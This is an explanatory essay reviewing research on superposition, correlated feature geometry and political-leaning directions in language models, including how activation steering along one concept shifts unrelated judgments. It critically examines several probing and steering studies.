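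Real text only roughly follows a few themes, so the leaks don't match the signal exactly, but they can still improve a reading. For example, the word "Christmas" on its own gives a reading of only about 0.2 instead of 1. Its direction is close to that of "December", so when both words appear, the leak from "December" brings the reading nearer to 1. Interference improved the reading in 81 per cent of the test examples that contained "Christmas". When a text contains many December-related words but not "Christmas", the bias and the ReLU suppress most of the false signal.

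The network's representations of the months form a circle, because January appears more often with February and December than with August. This also helps prevent a false signal for "Christmas" when a text names all twelve months and so gives no information about the season. Months on opposite sides of the circle have effects on that signal that nearly cancel.

### When each picture applies

The two results conflict less than they first appear to. Elhage and colleagues also found that correlated features move together when the network runs out of room. Prieto and colleagues point out that the feature pairs in that study were unusual because the strengths of the two features varied separately. The difference between the strengths therefore carried a lot of information, which a network would lose by putting both features in the same direction. In text, by contrast, the fact that a passage is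 about winter is most of what a network needs to predict "December" and "snow".

Prieto and colleagues produced both arrangements by storing twelve made-up features, correlated like the months of the year, in networks that differed only in width. With fewer than six dimensions, the features formed a circle, with the most correlated ones next to each other. From six to about ten dimensions, they formed opposite pairs, and the ReLU removed the interference. With twelve, each feature had its own direction.

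A network is likely to represent correlated features at right angles when it has room to spare and each feature carries information of its own, but in close directions when many features follow a few common patterns and it has to compress them heavily. Between these extremes the outcome is hard to predict, and Prieto and colleagues say they have no complete mathematical account of which mechanism dominates.

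Political tastes look more like the second case, since DellaPosta and colleagues counted thousands of lifestyle correlations, many of which line up with ideology. But most are individually weak. Being liberal predicts a writer's taste for lattes far less reliably than December predicts Christmas, so the same mechanism should bring politics and coffee only slightly closer together.

How often a word appears also affects how much its representation overlaps with others. As Prieto and colleagues widened their autoencoder, the representations of the months moved to right angles with one another, while those of the Roman numerals still overlapped in an orderly pattern. Even words that the network could barely reconstruct formed sensible clusters. They had almost no direction of their own, so the network represented them mostly through the words they appeared with. A language model might do something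 similar with an obscure country singer, storing little about the singer's music and a lot about the typical fan. If so, political associations would make up a larger share of what the model represents about rarely mentioned things than about well-known ones, though nobody seems to have tested this.

### Concepts that never appear together

Country music and opposition to gun control need not appear in the same sentence for their features to overlap. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, show why, using word embeddings. These are older and simpler models that give each word one fixed vector and learn only from how often pairs of words appear near each other. With enough dimensions, the inner product of two word vectors comes out close to

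log( *P*ᵢⱼ / (*P*ᵢ × *P*ⱼ) )

where *P*ᵢⱼ is how often the two words appear together, and *P*ᵢ and *P*ⱼ are how often each appears at all. If they meet exactly as often as chance would predict, the ratio is 1 and the inner product is 0. If they meet three times as often, the inner product is about 1.1. In these models, then, overlap is close to a direct record of co-occurrence.

Karkada and colleagues then deleted every co-occurrence between two months from their counts for English Wikipedia, and built vectors with 1,000 dimensions for 25,000 words. The months still formed a circle in the right order, because their co-occurrences with other words contained enough information about the season to place them. For example, "ski" appears more with "December" than with "August", and "beach" does the reverse. A few strongly seasonal words were enough to produce the circle, but number words from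 "one" to "seventeen", which have no season, were not.

The season here is a latent variable, which no single word records but which affects how often many words appear. A writer's politics could be another. If country music and gun rights both tend to appear with "pickup", "church" and "Texas", a model could place them near each other even if no text mentions both. Removing the texts that directly link a taste to a political view might therefore leave most of the association in place. This is an extrapolation from months to politics, and the season affects vocabulary far more than a writer's party does.

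A network can also arrange concepts in an orderly geometry without learning it from co-occurrence. Prieto and colleagues trained a small network to predict the compass direction from one American city to another. They showed it each pair of cities at most once, so no two cities appeared together more often than any others. The network still laid the cities out as a map, because coordinates made the task easy. A language model that constantly has to predict how partisans will continue a sentence could likewise learn a scale of political lean. A taste and a policy view might then both depend on this one quantity, rather than on two separate features that overlap.

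### Meaningful and accidental overlap

*Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) separates two reasons for features to share dimensions. Days of the week share a small space because they are related, and their arrangement records their order. For political associations, this meaningful overlap comes from concepts appearing together in text. Overlap can also be accidental, when a network lacks room to give each feature its own dimensions. Marine biology and abstract algebra might share dimensions only because they almost never appear in the same text, which lets the network tell them apart from context. Either kind of overlap could produce side effects when a researcher steers or fine-tunes a model.

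Chance can also cause features to overlap. Shi and colleagues describe work in which single neurons came to respond to several features, even though the network had enough dimensions to represent each one separately, because the random starting weights happened to favour the same neuron for each.

A single cosine doesn't show which sort of overlap is present, so Ivanov and colleagues look at how all the features fit together. In their illustration, a network stores "rock", "paper", "scissors", "heads" and "tails" in three dimensions. The first three form a triangle in a plane, and "heads" and "tails" point in opposite directions along a line perpendicular to it. A sparse autoencoder would return five separate directions and lose the grouping.

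The grouping can be recovered with a matrix called the frame operator. For any direction of length 1, it gives the sum of the squared inner products of all the features with that direction. This sum is 3/2 for every direction in the plane of the three hand signs, and 2 along the line of the two sides of the coin. Parts of the space with different sums are called eigenspaces, and features can interfere with each other only if they are in the same eigenspace. The result doesn't depend on the order in which a researcher lists the features, which matters in a real model because nobody knows the groups beforehand.

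The method could show whether a language model's country-music feature belongs to the same group as its political features or only overlaps slightly with one of them. It uses only the weights, so it can't show why a group exists. To find that out, a researcher has to compare the geometry with how often the concepts appear together in text. Ivanov and colleagues proved the tidy grouping only for toy networks that have used up all their capacity.

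### Which associations recur from model to model

Meaningful overlap should recur in models that learn from similar text. Accidental overlap should mostly differ between training runs, because many arrangements save the same amount of space and the random starting weights determine which one the model learns.

Stevinson and colleagues tested whether data determines the geometry in this way. They mainly wanted to explain why tiny changes to an image can fool a classifier, but they began with small networks that had to pick which of several classes had the most evidence in the input. The networks had a third as many hidden dimensions as classes. For each type of data, they trained ten networks from different random starting weights and calculated the cosine between every pair of class directions in each network. They then measured how closely these cosines agreed between any two networks, where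 1 is perfect agreement.

- When the inputs were unrelated, agreement was 0.17 to 0.18.
- When the classes went together in pairs, it was 0.25 to 0.47.
- When all the classes went together in a circular pattern, like the months, it was 0.80 to 0.92.

The pairs moved to right angles, as in the work of Elhage and colleagues, but their position relative to everything else could still vary. Only the overall pattern fixed the whole arrangement. Networks that shared a geometry also shared weaknesses. Input changes designed to fool one network fooled another 98 per cent of the time when the inputs followed the circular pattern, and 5 per cent of the time when the inputs were unrelated.

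Image classifiers gave a similar result, with agreement between training runs of 0.80 to 0.99 and "cat" close to "dog". But the order of the classes became random from run to run when training started from a network that had already learned from millions of other images. This network classified the new images almost perfectly. It hardly ever confused one class with another, so there was no pattern of similarity left to determine the order.

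Comparing separately trained models is a simple first check on where a political correlation comes from. If models from several companies all associate conservatism with country music, the link probably comes from the training text. If only one model associates it with the colour green, an accident of training is more likely. The models must have separate origins, because those derived from a common parent inherit its accidents. The check also can't distinguish overlapping features from an inferred persona, since different models trained on similar text would learn the same stereotypes.

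### From toy networks to language models

Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Later work has partly answered that question. Karkada and colleagues found the geometry their theory predicts in both word embeddings and the hidden states of a large language model. Prieto and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer, the type of network language models use, to list the words that had appeared so far in a text. It also produced clusters of related words and a circle of months. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) reports that in real language models, the average effect of attention over a large body of text closely tracks how often words appear together, which may explain why simple co-occurrence matters so much in far more complex models.

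A large model can use far fewer dimensions than it has, so the tight-bottleneck argument may still apply to it. In image classifiers with 384 dimensions, Stevinson and colleagues found that 29 accounted for 95 per cent of the variation under light weight decay, and only 6 under heavy weight decay. These figures don't transfer directly to language models, which have to represent vastly more than the ten types of image these classifiers sorted.

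A bigger difference is that language models use context. A word embedding has one vector for "May", whether it means the month or the verb, while a language model can represent the two differently depending on the surrounding words. Karkada and colleagues found that when the prompt made the meaning clear, the circle of months became rounder from layer to layer. The political and spatial senses of "right" might likewise overlap strongly in the first layer and hardly at all in later ones, so a cosine measured on isolated words may be a poor guide to what happens when a model answers a question.

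The toy networks also read each feature along the same direction they stored it in, but a language model doesn't have to. In the 60-degree example, a later layer could read the second feature along (0, 1.15) instead of (0.5, 0.87). The inner product is then 0 with the first stored direction and 1 with the second, so the leak disappears even though the stored directions are unchanged. A network with more features than dimensions can't do this for every feature at once, but it can do it for some. A cosine of 0.3 between the directions for country music and conservatism would therefore show that interference is possible, but a researcher would still have to change one of them inside the model and check whether answers about the other change.

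## Where political leaning is represented and what else it controls

To change a model's politics by steering its activations, researchers first have to find a direction that represents political leaning. They usually train a probe on texts whose leaning is known, then use the probe's weights as the steering vector. The choice of texts strongly affects what else changes along with the model's politics.

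### A direction from legislators' votes

*Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models* (Kim, Evans and Schein, 2025) uses DW-NOMINATE, a score that political scientists calculate from votes in the US Congress. The method places members who vote alike close together, so nobody has to decide which bills are liberal. The score's first dimension runs from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative).

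For each of the 552 politicians with a score for the 2019–2021 Congress, the team asked three small open models to generate a statement by that politician and recorded the output of every attention head. Heads are the parallel units that make up an attention block. Llama 2 7B has 1,024 of them, and the team used a separate probe for each.

The best head's predictions for politicians left out of training had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with the true scores in all three models. Most of the good heads were in the middle layers. Probes trained on shuffled scores reached only about 0.15, so having many numbers to fit doesn't by itself explain the result. More flexible probes did hardly any better, which supports treating political leaning as a direction.

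Most of that 0.85 comes from telling Democrats and Republicans apart. If two parties were equal in size and didn't overlap on the scale, which is close to the truth in Congress, a probe that got everyone's party right but ordered the members of each party at random would score 0.75. The probes scored higher than that, so they must also have picked up some differences between moderates and hardliners.

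The same probes also predicted the slant of news outlets, which they weren't trained on. When the models wrote as one of 400 outlets, the combined predictions of the 32 best heads correlated at 0.72 to 0.80 with published slant ratings, so the direction isn't just a memorised list of congressional scores.

Kim and colleagues steered the models by adding the probes' vectors to between 16 and 96 heads, and generated 1,134 short essays on nine issues. GPT-4o, whose ratings of a sample had closely matched those of ten people, rated how liberal or conservative each essay was. The correlation between steering and rated slant was 0.61 in Llama 2 and just under 0.4 in the other two models. Steering worked best on immigration and abortion and worst on free speech and trust in science. On gun control and climate change, the models also wrote much longer essays when steered left. They may have had more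 material for that side, or the vectors may also encode something about length.

### A direction from 190,491 tweets

*The Amplifying Mirror* (Tam, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 190,491 tweets posted by sitting members of Congress between September 2016 and February 2023. The model identified the author's party correctly 64.4 per cent of the time when asked directly. Tam then trained a probe on the activations at every layer.

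Tam measured these probes by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen Republican tweet gets a higher score than a randomly chosen Democratic one. Probes on the first layers did little better than the 0.5 expected from guessing, but the AUC passed 0.92 at layer 14 and was 0.945 at layer 18, or 0.935 on tweets left out of training. Tam doesn't report putting all of a member's tweets in the same set, training or test, so some of this performance may come from the habits of individual members.

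A simpler direction, the average activation for Republican tweets minus the average for Democratic ones, did much worse, with an AUC of 0.715 at layer 18. Tam takes the gap as a sign that partisanship occupies more than one dimension, but the gap could also appear if it occupied only one. Suppose one unit of Republican lean adds (1, 0) to a hidden state, and one unit of some topic, equally common in both parties' tweets, adds (1, 1). The difference between the party averages is then (1, 0), but projecting onto that direction gives the lean plus the topic. A trained probe would learn the direction (1, −1), which cancels the topic and leaves only the lean.

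A direction that classifies better can be worse for steering. Adding (1, −1) to the hidden state adds two units of Republican lean and removes one unit of the topic, whereas adding the simple difference of averages would add only the lean. If steering with a probe's weights changes a model's answer about something unrelated, the cause could be a correction like this subtraction of the topic, which helps the probe classify tweets but has nothing to do with how the model connects the two subjects.

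Tam also trained a sparse autoencoder on layer 18, with 32,768 features, up to 64 of which could be active at once. These features predicted party nearly as well as the raw activations (0.911 against 0.935). Five of the ten features with the largest weights had a clear political theme. One was active on Republican attacks over tax collection, immigration enforcement and censorship, and another on Democratic tweets about voting rights. At least one of the other five responded about equally to angry language from both parties. The partisan direction therefore combines many narrower features.

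Tam then steered the model on 150 political prompts by adding the direction, scaled to 15 to 30 per cent of the hidden state's length. The model completed "Medicare for All would" with a promise of coverage for every American when steered left. When steered right, it called the policy "a nightmare for taxpayers" and attributed the words to a Republican congressman. The model often made up quotations like this one, usually attributing them to real people whose politics matched the steering.

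Tam prints the results for five of these prompts, and only three clearly went the expected way. On repealing Obamacare, the model opposed repeal whichever way Tam steered it. On adding seats to the Supreme Court, the model quoted Barack Obama calling the idea a grave threat when steered left, and explained why a law adding seats would be constitutional when steered right. Tam describes the outputs but doesn't score them, so it isn't clear how often steering worked across all 150 prompts.

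Removing the direction also had uneven effects. The model's description of Bernie Sanders became a plain biography, but its answer on Medicare for All still sounded conservative. Tam suggests that some of the political leaning may lie along other directions, or that later layers may rebuild it.

### Which city to move to

Tam also steered the model on five questions with no explicit political content, all at the lowest strength of 15 per cent.

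| Question | Steered left | Steered right |
|---|---|---|
| What the American Dream means today | A book by Ta-Nehisi Coates on how the ideal served to justify brutality against people of colour | An episode of *The Federalist Radio Hour* about a book on American history and liberty |
| Best places in the US to move to | Austin, Portland, Denver, Seattle | Oklahoma City, Omaha, Des Moines, Kansas City, Tulsa |
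| Biggest challenge for young people | Social media, mental health, climate change, economic uncertainty | Affordable housing, good education, jobs that pay a living wage |
| Which car to buy | Honda CR-V | A list starting with the Tesla Model 3 and Toyota Prius |
| Best energy source for a home | Electricity, natural gas, solar | Electricity, natural gas, solar |

In Tam's reading, steering changed the first three answers but not the last two. Tam concludes that the partisan direction affects only questions on which the training text was already partisan. If that is right, the relocation answers are a clear case of a political stance controlling an unrelated choice.

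The printed answers don't fit this reading very well. Only the answers about home energy are really the same. The two car answers differ, and unexpectedly, the rightward one recommended electric and hybrid cars. The rightward answer about young people includes living wages and affordable housing, which Democrats often campaign on. The remaining questions are about where to live and the American Dream, and the second is a political topic.

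Even there, the model used different standards in its two answers. When steered left, it praised music, technology jobs and food trucks, and when steered right, it listed the most affordable cities according to a moving company. Once a model has written "most affordable", Oklahoma City and Tulsa are likely to follow whatever its politics. Steering may have changed the standard from lifestyle to cost, which then changed the list of cities.

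Tam shows one answer for each direction and no unsteered answer to compare them with. Models usually choose their words with some randomness, so two ordinary runs could also recommend different cities. Tam also doesn't report steering with random vectors of the same length, and any vector that large might disturb the answer. If many random vectors also moved the model between Seattle and Tulsa, there would be no reason to attribute the change to the partisan direction.

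The link between conservatism and cities like Tulsa may come from Tam's choice of data rather than from the model. Members of Congress tweet constantly about the places they represent. In these years Oklahoma and Nebraska sent almost only Republicans to Congress, while Seattle, Portland and Denver sent Democrats. A probe trained to tell the parties' tweets apart can use place names, so the rightward vector may partly represent places like Oklahoma. Kansas City doesn't fit this explanation, because its long-serving congressman is a Democrat. But as long as this explanation is possible, the answers can't establish that the model itself connects conservatism with Tulsa.

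### What else separates the two parties' texts

The same problem arises with anything that differs between the two sets of texts. Suppose that Republican tweets differ from Democratic ones in two ways, conservatism and a focus on the Great Plains, and that the model represents these as perpendicular directions. Suppose also that the partisan direction has length 1 and combines 0.8 units of conservatism with 0.6 units of Great Plains. Steering at a strength of 5 then adds 4 units of conservatism and 3 units of Great Plains. This would change the model's advice on where to live, even though it represents politics and geography separately.

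A follow-up, *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026), gives a real example. It compares Llama 3.1 8B before and after the training that turned it into an assistant, using 84 prompts, most of them political. The assistant's answers were balanced, but its activations had an average score of 0.169, on the Republican side of the scale. About two thirds of that score was a constant that came from the average tweet in the data. The feature that contributed most responded to formal layout, such as numbered points and cited statistics. Republicans wrote 18 of its 20 most typical tweets. An orderly list therefore scored as slightly Republican, and steering along the direction should add a little of that style.

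Another feature seems to link politics with everyday choices. Tam describes it as social-justice advocacy because 28 of its 30 most typical tweets were Democratic tweets about issues such as abortion and guns. In the original model, it was also active on prompts about a healthy breakfast, retirement savings and buying a car. The model may represent consumer advice and progressive advocacy with some of the same features. But a feature for something broader, such as giving earnest advice, could produce the same pattern, because Tam's autoencoder learned only from politicians' tweets, where nearly every feature will look political.

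The follow-up also tested steering with single features. Adding the feature for attacks on President Biden made the original model call federal diversity programmes a joke, while the assistant model still described them neutrally. It did not change either model's advice on cooking a steak. Tam concludes that assistant training cut the link between partisan features and the model's output.

This conclusion is too strong, because the same assistant had responded to the whole partisan direction in the earlier study. The anti-Biden feature moved the partisan score only an eighth as far as the full direction did at the same setting, so it may have been too weak. A feature that Tam classes as style, found in tweets about energy, taxes and spending, moved the score almost as far as the anti-Biden one (1.29 compared with 1.46), so the full direction carries about as much of this style as of hostility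 to Biden. The follow-up's "control condition" is the full partisan direction again, not a random one.

### One axis or several

A direction built from party labels also mixes different kinds of political belief. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, give the example of France's National Front, a party that people usually call far right although it supports left-leaning economic policies. They replaced the single left–right axis with four:

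- economic, from equality to markets
- diplomatic, from global cooperation to the nation
- civil, from liberty to authority
- society, from progress to tradition

The researchers had GPT-4o write roughly 10,000 left-leaning and right-leaning statements on 970 news headlines. They used these statements to build a vector for each end of each axis at every layer of eight open models.

In layer 8 of Llama 3 8B, the vector for economic equality, a left-wing position, had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the vector for civil authority, a right-wing position. By layer 28 the similarity was −0.17. Someone who steered the model towards equality at layer 8 would therefore also push it towards authority, and could easily mistake the result for a single political change.

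Part of the overlap may come from the definitions. The keywords for economic equality include regulation and a planned economy, and those for civil authority include regulation and centralisation, so both describe a powerful state. The method may also contribute, because Hu and colleagues derived the two vectors from the direction along which pairs of opposing statements differed most, which is not necessarily the political one. In Mistral 7B, vectors made this way identified a statement's lean only 54 per cent of the time on average, barely better than guessing. In Llama 3 8B the figure was 84 per cent. Ordinary probes reached at least 92 per cent in all but one of the models, where they scored just under that.

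The stronger evidence against a single axis comes from statements unlike those in the training data. An ordinary left–right probe did about as well as the four separate ones on statements similar to the training data, but its accuracy fell on statements from a political quiz and a media-bias website, while theirs held up. The single probe had evidently learned something that separated left from right in GPT-4o's statements but not elsewhere.

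This is consistent with Kim and colleagues' success with one dimension, because American politicians' views on taxes, immigration and abortion line up so closely that a single score predicts most of their votes. A probe can therefore do well with one direction even if the model represents each subject separately. Kim and colleagues warn that one axis may work less well in countries with less polarised politics. Steering is a harder test than prediction because it shows whether shifting the model along one direction changes different kinds of political behaviour together.

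### Judging bias, casting votes and refusing to answer

Zhang (2025), in *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, ran that test on three models, using directions found by Kim and colleagues' method. Zhang first had the models judge whether 240 political statements were liberal or conservative. When steered left, Llama 2 7B labelled more of the statements conservative, as though its reference point for the centre had moved. With 32 heads steered, the correlation between steering and the average label was −0.97. Because this correlation comes from only seven averages, it shows that the change was steady, but not that it was large.

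Llama 3.1 8B mostly did the opposite. Steering it left made it call more statements liberal when 8, 16, 64 or 96 heads were steered, but fewer with 32. The probes had learned to predict the same scores in both models, yet adding their vectors usually had opposite effects. Zhang suggests that Llama 3.1 doesn't separate taking a political position from recognizing one in a text. The reversal at 32 heads is hard to reconcile with that explanation, or with any in which a single variable controls the model's political stance.

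Steering had even less predictable effects on simulated votes. Zhang told the models to answer as a liberal or a conservative and asked whether they would vote for Joe Biden or Donald Trump. The liberal persona chose Biden almost regardless of steering. With the conservative persona, steering to the right made Llama 2 more likely to choose Biden, while Llama 3.1 shifted as expected and Qwen 2.5 7B hardly changed. Zhang concludes that political language and vote choice depend on partly separate representations. But the prompt already stated the voter's ideology, so steering had little room to change the vote. Describing the voter only by age and occupation would have made a better test.

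*Auditing Emotion-Vector-Steered Political Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* found a similar split with a different kind of steering. Adding vectors for positive emotions moved the models' answers on individual policies to the left, and adding negative ones moved them to the right, but the models' ranking of political parties did not change in any of the 84 steered conditions. A model's policy views can evidently shift without changing its party preference, and part of what looks like a political direction may represent emotion instead.

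Steering can also change whether a model answers at all. Kabir, Esterling and Dong (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, steered Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B towards conservative answers on 126 political statements. Gemma gave more conservative answers and didn't refuse. The main effect on Llama was more refusals, and on average it gave no usable answer in 6 to 11 per cent of cases, depending on the method. Anyone who counted only Llama's liberal answers would see fewer of them and might conclude that the model had become more conservative.

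Kabir and colleagues attribute the refusals to what they call a lack of ideological depth. Using published sparse autoencoders, they found that a typical statement activated 7.3 times as many features in Gemma as in Llama. They describe these as political features, but the count includes every active feature, whatever it represents. The two autoencoders also came from different projects, and the one for Llama was trained on the version without assistant training. Among only the features that differed between liberal and conservative answers, Gemma still had more, with 71 to Llama's 16.

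When the team removed those 71 features from Gemma, it began to refuse in some cases on most topics, often about one in ten. The team took this to mean that a model refuses when it lacks the concepts it needs to argue for a position. Removing 71 unrelated features might have had the same effect. Either way, an increase in refusals after steering doesn't necessarily mean that the model is following a safety rule.

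### From text to pictures

Zhang (2026), in a master's thesis also called *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, extended the method to images. Models that handle both text and images turn each part of a picture into the same kind of activation as a word, so Zhang could apply a political direction learned from text to photographs in Qwen3-VL.

On official portraits of 550 members of Congress, the probe's average score for a picture correlated at 0.54 with the member's DW-NOMINATE score. The model may have recognised some of the politicians, as Zhang points out, and the probe was trained on politicians' names. The direction may also have responded to sex or ethnicity, which would sort the portraits by party because Democrats in that Congress were much more often women or people of colour.

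When Zhang averaged each member's Twitter pictures, the correlation was 0.58. These pictures include crowds, graphics and memes as well as faces, so this is better evidence that the direction covers more than faces. In the image generator Janus-Pro, adding the text-based direction changed the people and the visual style in the pictures, although the written prompt stayed the same. This effect is much wider than a change of opinion, but it has the same problem as the list of cities. Political leaning in America correlates with age, sex, ethnicity and region, so a direction learned from politicians will partly represent those traits too.

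Narrower directions would help to separate these possibilities. Someone could repeat Tam's relocation question using the four vectors from Hu and colleagues, rebuilt from statements without place names. If only the tradition vector changed the answer from Seattle to Tulsa, the model would seem to associate the choice between those cities with traditional values more than with free markets or a strong state. If none of the four changed it, Tam's result most likely came from the place names in the tweets.

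## How moving a model along one concept moves its other judgments

Place names in politicians' tweets may explain why Tam's model recommended different cities when steered left and right. A cleaner test uses many pairs of concepts with known angles between them, so researchers can predict which judgments should move, in which direction and how far. Kozlowski and Boutyline ran such a test with everyday adjectives, and a follow-up study extended it to politics.

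### What people associate with what

Since the 1950s, psychologists have asked people to rate words on scales such as soft–hard and kind–cruel, even when the scale makes no literal sense for the word. For example, people might rate how kind or cruel winter is. They tend to rate soft things as kind and strong things as big. Much of the variation in ratings reflects how good, how strong and how active something seems.

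Kozlowski and Boutyline compared a modern version of this survey with the activations of language models. In the survey, 1,750 Americans rated 360 words, with about 24 people rating each word on each scale. The researchers used 32 of the scales and calculated how strongly the ratings on each pair correlated across the words.

The researchers put each word into four short prompts, such as a request to define it, and averaged the model's activations into one vector per word. They then built an axis for each scale from antonym pairs and measured how far each word lay along it. The correlation between these positions and the human ratings was above 0.8 on some scales and just above 0.3 on others.

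The angles between the axes matter more for spillover. When people's ratings on two scales were correlated, the model's axes for those scales also tended to point in similar directions. If the 32 axes were all at right angles, any three directions could account for only about 9 per cent of the variation among them. In Llama 3.2 3B, the three most important directions accounted for more than 45 per cent, and in Llama 3.1 70B for more than 33 per cent.

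An earlier study, *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline, 2025), found a similar pattern in the vectors that a model looks up for each token before its first layer. In Gemma 3 12B, the cosines between 28 axes correlated at 0.76 with the survey's correlations. The team also applied whitening, a transformation that removes correlations between a space's main directions of variation. This made the words' positions on the axes match human ratings about 20 per cent less well, so much of the overlap seems to reflect real associations.

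That study left out the liberal–conservative scale because people's ratings on it varied too much to give reliable averages. Most people agree on what is soft or hard, so a single set of angles may be enough for that scale, but it may not be enough for politics.

### Steering one word along another scale

To test whether the angles affect behaviour, Kozlowski and Boutyline asked the models questions like those in the survey, such as whether they associated a piano more with "soft" or with "hard". The prompt ended partway through the answer, so the next token gave the choice. The researchers recorded the probabilities of the two antonyms, then ran the prompt again while adding a different axis, such as beautiful–ugly, to the activations for "piano". The spillover was the resulting change in the probability of "soft". They repeated this for 360 words on 32 scales, steering in both directions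 along each of the 31 other axes, which gave about 714,000 steered answers per model.

The steering vector was added only to the tokens of the word being judged, such as "piano". A model predicts its answer from the last token of the prompt, so a vector added there could raise the score of "soft" directly, regardless of what the model had computed about pianos. A vector added at "piano" can affect the answer only if later attention blocks carry its effects to the end of the prompt. If steering along one concept also shifts other judgments, that is therefore good evidence that the model now treats the piano itself differently.

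Steering a model along one axis also moved its answers on other scales, roughly in proportion to the cosine similarity between the axes. Answers moved most on scales whose axes pointed the same way, moved in the opposite direction on scales whose axes pointed the other way, and changed little on scales whose axes were at right angles. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline had found the same when they edited the token vectors. In Gemma 3 1B, answers for the most closely aligned pairs shifted by about 10 percentage points on average.

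Some of these links come mostly from the meanings of the words, not from latent concept correlations. Kindness is a form of goodness, so a model that represents the words accurately will connect kind–cruel with good–bad. The link between soft–hard and kind–cruel is more like the political cases, because a soft cushion isn't literally kind and nothing in either word's definition connects the two.

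### The size of the spillover

Steering in these experiments changes a hidden state *h* as follows:

*h*′ = *h* + α ‖*h*‖ *f̂*

Here *f̂* is the steering axis scaled to length 1, ‖*h*‖ is the length of the hidden state, and α sets the length of the added vector as a fraction of it. To read the new state along another axis *g*, also scaled to length 1, a researcher takes the inner product:

*ĝ* · *h*′ = *ĝ* · *h* + α ‖*h*‖ (*ĝ* · *f̂*)

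The inner product in brackets is the cosine between the two axes, so steering along *f* changes the reading along *g* by

α ‖*h*‖ cos(*f*, *g*)

Suppose the hidden state has length 10 and α is 0.33, the value Kozlowski and Boutyline used, so the added vector has length 3.3. If the cosine between "hard" and "conservative" is 0.39, steering towards "hard" raises the reading for "conservative" by 3.3 × 0.39, or about 1.29. If the cosine is 0.08, the reading rises by only 0.26. Both cosines come from the same model, 0.39 when it answered as a conservative and 0.08 when it answered as a liberal.

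The formula holds for any vectors, so the discovery about language models is that their answers followed the readings. This doesn't always happen. Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, steered models towards mathematical concepts while they wrote about related ones. Steering raised the reading for a concept by up to 0.21 standard deviations, but another model acting as a judge didn't find the text to be any more about that concept. Inserting one sentence about the concept raised the reading by only 0.15, but the judge noticed it.

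Gangloff found that the direction that identifies texts about a mathematical concept was nearly perpendicular to the direction that makes the model write the concept's name. For emotions, the cosine between the two directions was several times larger, but still below 0.1 on average. An overlap between the directions that identify texts about politics and country music therefore doesn't necessarily affect what the model recommends.

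The formula also predicts that steering towards "hard" raises the reading for "conservative" exactly as much as the same amount of steering towards "conservative" raises the reading for "hard". Many real associations aren't symmetric like this. In the American coffee survey, a latte drinker was probably a liberal, but most liberals didn't prefer lattes, and a single cosine can't represent both facts. In Gangloff's tests, the concept vectors captured how closely two mathematical concepts were related but not which one included the other, although the model's activations did contain information about inclusion.

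### Why the large model hardly moved

Spillover was much smaller in Llama 3.1 70B than in the 3B model. Kozlowski and Boutyline think this is because the larger model is harder to steer, although its concepts could instead be more separate. Steering towards "soft" had about a tenth of the effect on the 70B model's soft–hard answers that it had on the 3B model's, so its other judgments would be expected to change less too.

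This reading is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why the 70B model is harder to steer. One possible reason is that the researchers added the vector later in the large model, at layer 40 (halfway through), than in the small one, at layer 8 (about 30 per cent of the way through). By layer 40, the large model may already have copied most of the relevant information about the piano to the end of the prompt, so a change to "piano" would have little effect.

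The scale of measurement could also contribute to the tenfold difference, which the researchers reported in percentage points. On that scale, a shift looks small when the model was already nearly certain. A shift that raises a probability from 50 to 73 per cent would raise one of 99 per cent only to 99.6. In Qwen3 1.7B, many spillovers looked close to zero for this reason, and they no longer clustered there when the researchers used a scale without this effect. If either explanation is right, the large model's associations could be as strong as the small one's.

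### A one-sentence instruction changes the angles

Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026), in *Persona Perspectives*, tested whether the angles stay the same when a model adopts a political point of view. In a system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation, they told the model to respond as an American liberal Democrat or conservative Republican. For comparison, they also ran it with a prompt asking for a helpful AI assistant and with no system prompt. They rebuilt 33 axes and the vectors for 9,493 common words under each condition. The study covered eight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, and the detailed results come from layer 24 of Llama 3.1 8B.

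With no system prompt, a word's position on the liberal–conservative axis was almost uncorrelated with its position on the good–bad axis (*r* = 0.02). Words nearer the good end tended to be nearer the liberal end under the liberal persona (*r* = 0.75) and nearer the conservative end under the conservative persona (*r* = 0.79). The helpful-assistant prompt produced only a weak correlation (*r* = 0.21).

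The axes themselves turned in the same way. In the table, a quality goes with "liberal" if its cosine is positive and with "conservative" if it is negative.

| Quality | Liberal persona | Conservative persona |
|---|---|---|
| Us (rather than them) | 0.52 | −0.48 |
| Good | 0.39 | −0.47 |
| Successful | 0.40 | −0.45 |
| Strong | 0.37 | −0.46 |
| Wise | 0.39 | −0.37 |

Without a system prompt, all five cosines were between −0.03 and 0.10.

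Each persona predictably approves of its own side, but the changes on other axes are more relevant to unrelated choices. Under the conservative persona, "hard" had a cosine of 0.39 with "conservative", as in the worked example, and also moved closer to "strong" and "certain". "Collective" had cosines of 0.35 with "strong" and 0.38 with "successful" under the liberal persona, but cosines near zero with both under the conservative one. The conservative persona also slightly aligned "masculine" with "strong".

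Kozlowski and colleagues then checked whether switching personas changed the models in the same way. For each of the 528 pairs of axes, they subtracted the cosine under the conservative persona from the cosine under the liberal one. The average correlation of these differences between models was 0.84. Subtracting removes associations that both personas share, such as the one between kindness and goodness, so they don't explain the agreement.

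They also compared the changes with partisan writing by training older word-embedding models on 69 million tokens each of liberal and conservative text from news, podcasts and campaign emails. The differences between the liberal and conservative embeddings correlated with the differences between the language models' personas at 0.64 on average. Since word embeddings are learned only from co-occurrence, this is good evidence that text statistics shape the angles. It also suggests that a language model has learned both sides' associations and that a prompt can select between them.

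The correlation of 0.64 may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the embedding settings after comparing several configurations. The liberal–conservative axis, which changed by far the most, also appears in 32 of the 528 pairs, and large changes disproportionately influence a correlation. Repeating the comparison without those pairs would show how well the models reproduce the subtler differences, such as those involving "hard" and "masculine".

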